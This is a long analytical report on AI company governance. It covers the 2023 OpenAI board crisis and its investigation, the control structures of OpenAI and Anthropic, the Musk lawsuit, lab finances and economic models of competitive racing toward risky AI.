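The departing directors had insisted on an investigation as a condition of leaving. Altman reportedly told two people he worried that even the existence of one would make him look guilty, but he denies this. The new board assigned Taylor and Summers to oversee the investigation, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman and that Altman would rejoin the board.

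The summary that OpenAI published with this announcement was less critical of the old board than the headline suggested. WilmerHale found that the one-sentence explanation had accurately stated the directors' reasons. They had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

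These findings do not settle whether Altman lied, which is what most people wanted to know. The directors could have given their true reasons and still been wrong about him. His conduct could also have been unacceptable without requiring dismissal, because a board may choose to replace a chief executive for much less than would require it to.

WilmerHale did not write a full report, which might have answered the question. According to people involved, its lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally, and the public got about 800 words. Taylor has said that the briefings made a written report unnecessary. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency, and an employee the lawyers interviewed said they were interested in the days around the dismissal rather than in Altman's record of honesty. Some of the lawyers responded that the review was independent and comprehensive,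 and Taylor also defended it. Sutskever said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too removed from the process to judge the investigation itself.

Shivon Zilis, a former director and the mother of four of Musk's children, testified that her greatest worry about the affair was the failure to tell the public what had happened, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She has obvious reasons to side with Musk, but her concern is reasonable, because the old board had said publicly that Altman was not candid and the new board cleared him without releasing the evidence.

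### Why the board acted and why it lost

Dishonesty towards the board is the best-supported explanation for the dismissal. The directors gave this reason at the time, WilmerHale found that they were sincere, and Toner and McCauley repeated it under oath years later. The explanation's main weakness is that it rests on many small incidents, most of which have an innocent explanation if taken alone. Toner said Altman always had one ready. The memo also does not quite match the public charge, because it is mostly about how Altman treated his executives, while the charge was about how he treated the directors. The memo probably confirmed suspicions the directors already held for other reasons.

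Toner has denied outsiders' speculation that a frightening technical advance had alarmed the board, and Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of AI very seriously and thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying, also concluded that the fight was mostly about ordinary business matters. But some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews, and Sutskever wrote that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating a safe AGI. The directors thought they could not oversee a dangerous technology if they could not believe Altman. They do not seem to have disagreed with him about how dangerous AI was or how fast to build it.

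Altman's allies described his removal as a coup by "effective altruists". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI an existential risk. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, and about its links to the Amodei family. But the two people who did most to start the process, Sutskever and Murati, were senior executives who worked with Altman every day. Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a year, had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", and knew Toner and McCauley only slightly.

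The removal was certainly in part a power struggle. Sutskever waited until he could count on the votes, and he had a personal grievance in the dispute involving Pachocki. Both sides also considered changing the board's membership. Brockman testified that he had supported removing Toner, according to Zeff's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Sutskever said that he had also supported it at least at one point, having thought her paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. These conflicts help explain why the vote came in November. A power struggle is less convincing as the underlying cause, because the directors who removed Altman gained so little. Sutskever did not try to become chief executive, and the independent directors owned no shares that a change of leader could have made more valuable.

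The board's inexperience does much more to explain why Altman's removal failed than why the directors decided on it. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' lack of experience in "board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, a surprising misjudgement given that Altman was popular and a share sale was worth millions to many of them. The memo named people who could confirm or correct its claims, but Sutskever knew of no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. The directors had not prepared a public case or made sure that Murati would defend their decision.

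Mowshowitz thinks the board could have won by explaining itself from the start. That would have improved its chances, but some of its mistakes came from the difficulty of preparing in secret. Warning Microsoft, interviewing witnesses and preparing the staff would have meant telling many people about the plan, and Sutskever believed that Altman would stop it if he found out. Secrecy allowed the board to reach a vote but left it with almost no allies the next morning. Even a well-prepared board would have faced Thrive's condition and Microsoft's offer.

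### Formal and effective control

The directors controlled the legal entity and could decide who held the title of chief executive, but they could not make the researchers stay, and the researchers' knowledge would have been the hardest part of OpenAI to replace. An ordinary company's board is also vulnerable to a mass resignation, but it rarely faces a partner that already has rights to the technology, owns the computers and is willing to hire everyone.

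The board could also have refused and accepted the consequences. If a board rules this out, people can force it to give in by threatening to make the business fail. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would contradict its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destruction could be consistent with the mission. The remark shocked employees, but it follows from the idea of a charity that puts humanity's safety above its own survival.

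In this case, though, refusing the staff's demands might not have served safety either. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same systems inside an ordinary company that no charity controlled. They never carried out the threat, so nobody knows how many would have left. Sutskever took it seriously enough to sign the letter, though he said he was not worried about his own shares.

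The board's formal power still gave it some leverage over the terms of Altman's return. He came back without a board seat, which he did not regain until March 2024, and he had to accept D'Angelo as a director and the investigation that the departing directors had demanded. But he also helped to choose the directors who would oversee that investigation, after consulting Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The dismissal had surprised Microsoft, and in the announcement of Altman's return, OpenAI gave it a non-voting observer who could attend the new board's meetings.

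Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had lost their board seats and had reason to blame the system rather than their own preparation. The events of November 2023 partly support their argument. Investors' money helped to defeat the board, but so did hundreds of employees, who had been given only one sentence explaining Altman's removal.

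## Legal structures meant to put the mission above profit

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as CEO within days. Since then, OpenAI has rewritten its structure under pressure from two state governments, and Anthropic has taken a different design to the stock market. Each design is meant to let someone put safety first when it conflicts with profit. Whether it would work depends on who appoints and removes the directors, who can change the rules, what information the overseers receive, and whether they can stop a release.

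### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity. It had no shareholders who could vote out its directors, but it also could not raise money by selling shares, and by 2019 it wanted billions of dollars. That March it created a capped-profit company, whose investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything the company earned beyond the caps would go to the charity.

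The nonprofit's board governed this business. According to OpenAI's announcement at the time, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A 100-fold cap on returns usually has little effect, because very few investments reach it. It would have mattered if AGI had made OpenAI one of the most profitable companies in history, as the founders had in mind.

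In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. An ordinary company could have made such a change with its shareholders' agreement, but a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and in Delaware the attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

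### The terms of October 2025

The recapitalisation that followed replaced capped stakes with ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rose enough. Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation is probably better off under this arrangement if OpenAI does fairly well, since it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. It could be much worse off in the extreme case the caps were designed for, in which profits far exceed them.

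OpenAI accepted conditions in return for the two states' agreement not to object. The fullest list is in the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, that gives its board the sole power to appoint the business's directors. The foundation's board can also remove directors, although the memorandum does not call this power exclusive. Even if other shareholders can remove a director too, the foundation would choose the replacement.

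The business needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself, and in most cases to create new shares that vote on directors. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its appointment rights. The state can then hire experts at the foundation's expense. The memorandum does not let California veto these changes, though three weeks would give it time to go to court. A more serious limitation is that many of these protections last only while the foundation holds its Class N stock, and the foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

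On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the business, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly see.

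The main weakness is that mostly the same people can sit on both boards. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, served only on the foundation's board. The rest may sit on both. Those who do must take annual training in their duties to each board from the business's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. Even with this training, people who approved a launch as directors of the business are unlikely to vote against it as directors of the foundation.

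The committee also has no authority over Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. Microsoft would keep those rights even if the committee halted a release.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but its directors have more discretion because no rule tells them to ignore profit in safety decisions. Public benefit law also lets shareholders choose the directors, and shareholders may not care about the public benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation, added to the standard public benefit corporation to address this problem.

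The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets it elect directors. This power grew in stages as the company aged and raised money.

The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and shareholders elect another three, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee, which the founders will probably control, has to consent. If the committee refuses, the company's employees decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The same procedure applies if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The common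 claim that the trust chooses four directors is therefore only roughly true.

The founders control the shareholders' three seats through another special share, Class F. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many ordinary shares the company issues. A company owned by the seven founders holds the share, and if no majority of them agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public. The share expires once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for now, that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will take over once enough founders have left.

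If Anthropic's trustees decided that a chief executive was releasing models recklessly, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would need four directors to do it, and they can install only three on their own. If the founders backed the chief executive, a staff vote could decide who controls the fourth seat. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to a safety argument than OpenAI's were in 2023, since many of them joined because of safety. But the structure gives employees a formal vote, and at OpenAI it was employees who did most to defeat the board.

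Sources disagree about how much the trust can block. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both are probably right in a sense. The company must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then press its directors to object and replace those who refused. But managers and the board decide whether to release a new version of Claude.

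The trust has also been slow to use its power. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four board seats, after a director resigned in May. The board then had six members and the chief executive could break ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others. The seat was still empty when the company filed its prospectus.

### Can shareholders override the trust?

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-generated summary, puts the general threshold at 85% from November 2024. That figure comes from an older version of the certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out a company's shares and their powers.

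Anthropic has since amended the certificate. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) read the version in force that October and found no such override. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of other shareholders. But the trust operates under a separate agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and loops presumes that this agreement gives a large majority some way to dissolve the trust. A second unpublished agreement may restrict which directors the trust can choose.

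Public investors are not the main threat here, because together they have at most 49.9% of the general vote and could not reach any supermajority counted on that basis unless the founders joined them. The founders would also need many other shareholders, at least if the threshold is near the old one. Still, a trust meant to hold a company accountable should not depend on an agreement that outsiders cannot read.

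### Where owners or a founder decide

Google DeepMind has no comparable body. It is part of Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders tried to win a more independent legal structure, but the attempt failed in 2021. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to the investor service Webull. Elon Musk has significant voting power over xAI through a similar share structure at SpaceX. xAI began as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

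A controlling founder is not necessarily worse for safety. Zuckerberg could cancel a model and investors could not force him to reverse the decision, but nobody has the power to make him cancel one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The foundation's board appoints all of them | The trust elects three and nominates one; shareholders, led by the founders, elect three | Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, where founders hold great voting power |
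| Who can remove them | The foundation, perhaps among others | The trust can remove its three; removing its nominee without cause needs the committee or a staff vote | The same shareholders |
| Who can change the rules | The company, with the foundation's approval for major changes and notice to California | Founders have most general votes; in October 2026 converting the trust's share needed its consent | The parent's board and shareholders |
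| What overseers learn | The safety chair sees what the company's directors regularly see | The trust gets advance notice of some major actions | Whatever managers tell the parent's board |
| Who can stop a release | Managers, the board or the foundation's safety committee | Managers or the board; the trust only through its directors | Managers, the parent's board or, in practice, a controlling founder |

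### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's 2024 lawsuit could have tested how far courts will enforce a nonprofit's founding promises. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty that arises when someone gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Musk argued that he had given $38 million on such terms, that OpenAI had broken them by becoming a business, and that the two men had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

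The court had to consider whether Musk's exchanges with the other founders had created a trust and, if so, whether the later restructuring had violated it. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and was suing because he could not control the company. The law on directors' duties was a little clearer than the facts, since a charity's directors serve its purpose rather than any owner. Musk's expert, David Schizer, testified about a board's power to dismiss a chief executive, but his testimony did not show that a donor can enforce the mission when the board declines to.

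Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also asked for Altman's removal from the board. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case (AP, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). The claim against Microsoft also failed.

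The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the case did not establish that OpenAI's conduct was proper or that a trust existed. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a factual question, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeal courts rarely overturn such findings.

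The result leaves enforcement mainly to the attorneys general. They have more legal authority than Musk did and no competing AI company to promote. But they are elected politicians with many other duties, and their states want to keep OpenAI's business. The California memorandum mentions the company's jobs and tax revenue before it mentions the safety committee.

### Do the structures restrain anyone?

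The best evidence that these legal structures constrain companies is OpenAI's 2024 plan to free its business from the nonprofit, which it had to abandon despite support from investors. OpenAI's charitable status gave two public officials the standing to intervene. Without that status, they would not have reviewed the plan, and OpenAI would probably not have a safety committee with a legal right to halt a release.

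Public benefit corporation status also gives directors a defence for rejecting a high offer that they would otherwise lack. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest against the price. Anthropic's directors could therefore turn down a lucrative offer from a buyer they considered reckless.

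But permission to refuse money makes little difference if directors want to accept it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would know how to measure the benefit. Executives who sincerely believe that their products will cure cancer can present almost any launch as a service to humanity. OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts on safety questions reduces this problem, but somebody still has to decide which questions are about safety.

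Neither design offers much protection against the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, most of which did not depend on votes. Anthropic has given strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mostly non-voting shares. The partners can't use these shares to elect directors, but they could still hire Anthropic's researchers, and Amazon and Google also supply much of its computing power.

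The trustees' backgrounds also matter. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty in October. All four are distinguished people with reputations to protect, but none made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If so, the trustees might handle a financial scandal well but struggle to tell whether a technical warning was serious.

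So far, the law has done more to protect these structures than to change what the companies release. The conditions that Delaware and California imposed in 2025 confirm that OpenAI's committee can halt a model, but they do not record a case in which it has done so.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's new shareholders cannot use their votes to overturn its mission. According to the prospectus, buyers of ordinary shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Investors have become used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites a count in which 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is still unusual because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the spectacles company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

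Listing a public benefit corporation on a stock exchange makes it easier for shareholders to sue its directors. Delaware allows shareholders to claim that directors failed to balance their duties, but normally only if the claimants own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would cost about $26 billion, roughly 13,000 times as much. A shareholder could sue over neglect of either safety or profit. Directors would win most such cases, because the law protects decisions that are informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgement.

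The share price may matter more than lawsuits. Public shareholders who dislike a delayed release cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling price makes Anthropic employees who own stock poorer. Before the listing, employees could only occasionally see what their shares would fetch, whereas now they can check at any time. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Investors who cannot pressure the board directly can therefore still do so through employees. OpenAI would face similar pressure if it lists in 2027, although its employees have no formal say over directors.

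Gadinis also expects a benefit from listing, because listed companies have to publish their finances and answer investors' questions. He thinks this could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. Outsiders have already benefited, since the prospectus described the powers of the founders' share in detail. But investors learn little from financial reporting about why a company released a particular model or who objected.

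*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes to fill that gap with a register of decisions. Before a laboratory trains or releases a system, or sets AI agents to work, it would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary naming the person responsible and anyone who had overridden a warning. The summary would also show whether anyone had objected, but the objectors' names would stay confidential.

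Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that a power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. They would accept an honest statement that nobody has done so. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish such a statement without slowing down or revealing anything about their models' capabilities. The proposal is deliberately modest. Of the fifty older safeguards the researchers coded, almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

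A register would have helped in 2023, when OpenAI's directors and Altman disagreed about what he had told them and which safety reviews had taken place, but it would not have given the directors more support among staff or investors. It could also become a formality. According to the paper, a company might log objections only after making its decision, so the record would show that dissent was heard without showing that it could have changed the outcome. Executives who expect to be named beside an overridden warning also have a reason to discourage written warnings.

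## How money and competition push towards speed

Even a board with clear authority to delay a model has to consider what the delay would cost, and that cost has grown quickly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers use the term "race dynamics" for the pressure on each developer to move faster or take more risk because its rivals might. The companies' accounts show where some of this pressure comes from. Researchers need theory and experiments to estimate its strength, because they cannot observe the same companies developing AI without competitors.

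### What the two companies earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The loss was mostly an accounting entry. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and its debt to the noteholders grew as the shares became more valuable. Excluding this and other non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

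Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, puts Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 at more than $8 billion. In the last quarter of that year, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, but by the second quarter of 2026 it took in just over two dollars.

OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but The Wall Street Journal judged it "far off from profitability", as quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter, which means the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors,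 cites OpenAI's audited figures for 2025, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, not an official filing. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

Anthropic has also found it easier than OpenAI to raise money. Its offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The company received about $79 billion of the proceeds before fees, and existing holders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered both figures and secured about $11 billion, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. That amount roughly equals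 OpenAI's operating loss for one quarter, although some of the loss is probably share-based pay, which uses no cash.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 45% to 47% | About 50% |
| Operating result for the quarter | Adjusted profit of 11% of revenue | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | More than $8 billion | $20.9 billion |
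| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion in the current funding round |
| New money, autumn 2026 | $79 billion before fees | About $11 billion of a possible $20 billion |
| Stock market | Listed on 19 November 2026 | Planned for the first half of 2027 |

### What a delay costs

The computing contracts are the most direct reason to release a model early. Tully counts seven of them at Anthropic, worth $630 billion. The company cannot cancel about 70% of that amount, so it must pay whether or not it has a new product. If a finished model would raise revenue by 10%, holding it back for two weeks of extra tests would cost about $250 million in sales at the third-quarter rate, and the computing bills would stay the same.

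Anthropic could easily afford that, since it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing. A delay is much more dangerous if a competitor uses it to win customers who do not come back. *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks this happened mainly because its models had become less useful relative to the competition. Customers disliked several versions of Claude, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip. If he is mostly right, a few months with the second-best model can sharply slow a company's growth.

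A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, and few investors would pay that much unless they expected the company to keep growing.

OpenAI is under more immediate pressure because it needs outside money to keep operating. In October it reported annualised revenue (an estimate of a year's revenue from recent sales) of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). A successful launch would therefore help OpenAI both raise money and go public. Altman had called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort, but OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. Although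 this was not a safety decision, it suggests how a stated preference can give way when a company needs money.

Employees feel the pressure through their shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An engineer with 100,000 shares who sold 10% at the opening price would have received $1.1 million, and her remaining shares would have lost almost $1.5 million in value by mid-afternoon. She might still report a dangerous test result, but she would have just seen how much money she could lose if a postponed launch lowered the share price.

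Even a company with plenty of cash has a reason to hurry if it believes that a better model speeds up work on the next one, because a small lead could then keep growing. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

### An early model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the resulting problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

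How far a team will cut safety depends on how much it minds losing, which is represented in the model by enmity, e. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ. It will want to do so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety no higher than Δ/e.

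With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. The same team wins in both cases, and the danger comes from its dropping precautions to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it.

In a model of an AI race by Armstrong and his co-authors, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. But each team in the model makes only one decision, and the model leaves out customers, regulators and time to learn from mistakes.

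### Gan's model of speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much faster competing laboratories would move than they would under a rule that bound them all. Gan's model covers the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, "catastrophe" means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI.

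Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3%. P is slightly below 12% because the model counts only the first catastrophe. The gap between H and P widens as H increases. When H is 1.39, P is 75%, and halving H lowers P to 50%, not 37.5%.

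Each of three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get whatever is left. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces both. In the baseline, one extra year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore gives laboratories time to learn more about safety, but they also spend more months with each dangerous model.

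A competing laboratory has two reasons to hurry. First, it considers only its own loss from a catastrophe, although a catastrophe caused by its haste would make all three laboratories lose everything they hope to earn. Second, it wants a commercial prize that it is more likely to win if it arrives early. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The industry as a whole gains nothing from racing for the prize, because one of the laboratories wins it however fast they all go.

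Gan combines the forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce H before it seems worthwhile. Under a common rule, the answer is just r, the monthly discount rate, which measures the cost of waiting for money. Gan sets it at 0.25%. A racing laboratory instead requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total gains. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. The total of about 8.3% is 33 times the amount required under the common rule. A racing laboratory would refuse a month's delay that reduced H by 0.05, even though the three together would accept the month for a twentieth of that reduction.

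| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

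The common rule would almost stop capability research, and no government or company is proposing anything that drastic. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it leaves nearly an even chance of catastrophe. If one laboratory adopted the full rule alone, the other two would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if all three laboratories followed it.

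Laboratories respond to higher safety spending by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, they put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the probability would be 4.1%. By this reasoning, the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

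In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the laboratories to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. This need not conflict with the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that information increases danger, because their model lets teams see how close their rivals are, whereas in Gan's the rivals receive the discovery itself. Real companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign competitors could read whatever they published.

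### How much of this Gan assumed

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model provides no new evidence that either number is right. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would use half their computing power for capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. Competition between the laboratories appears strong because it has to account for a speed that Gan had already assumed.

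This matters most for the claim that the prize is the main cause of the race. Gan reports that removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% of the original gap if the laboratories already take full account of the danger they create. The average of the two is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the average is 44%, so more of the problem comes from each laboratory's neglect of the others' losses.

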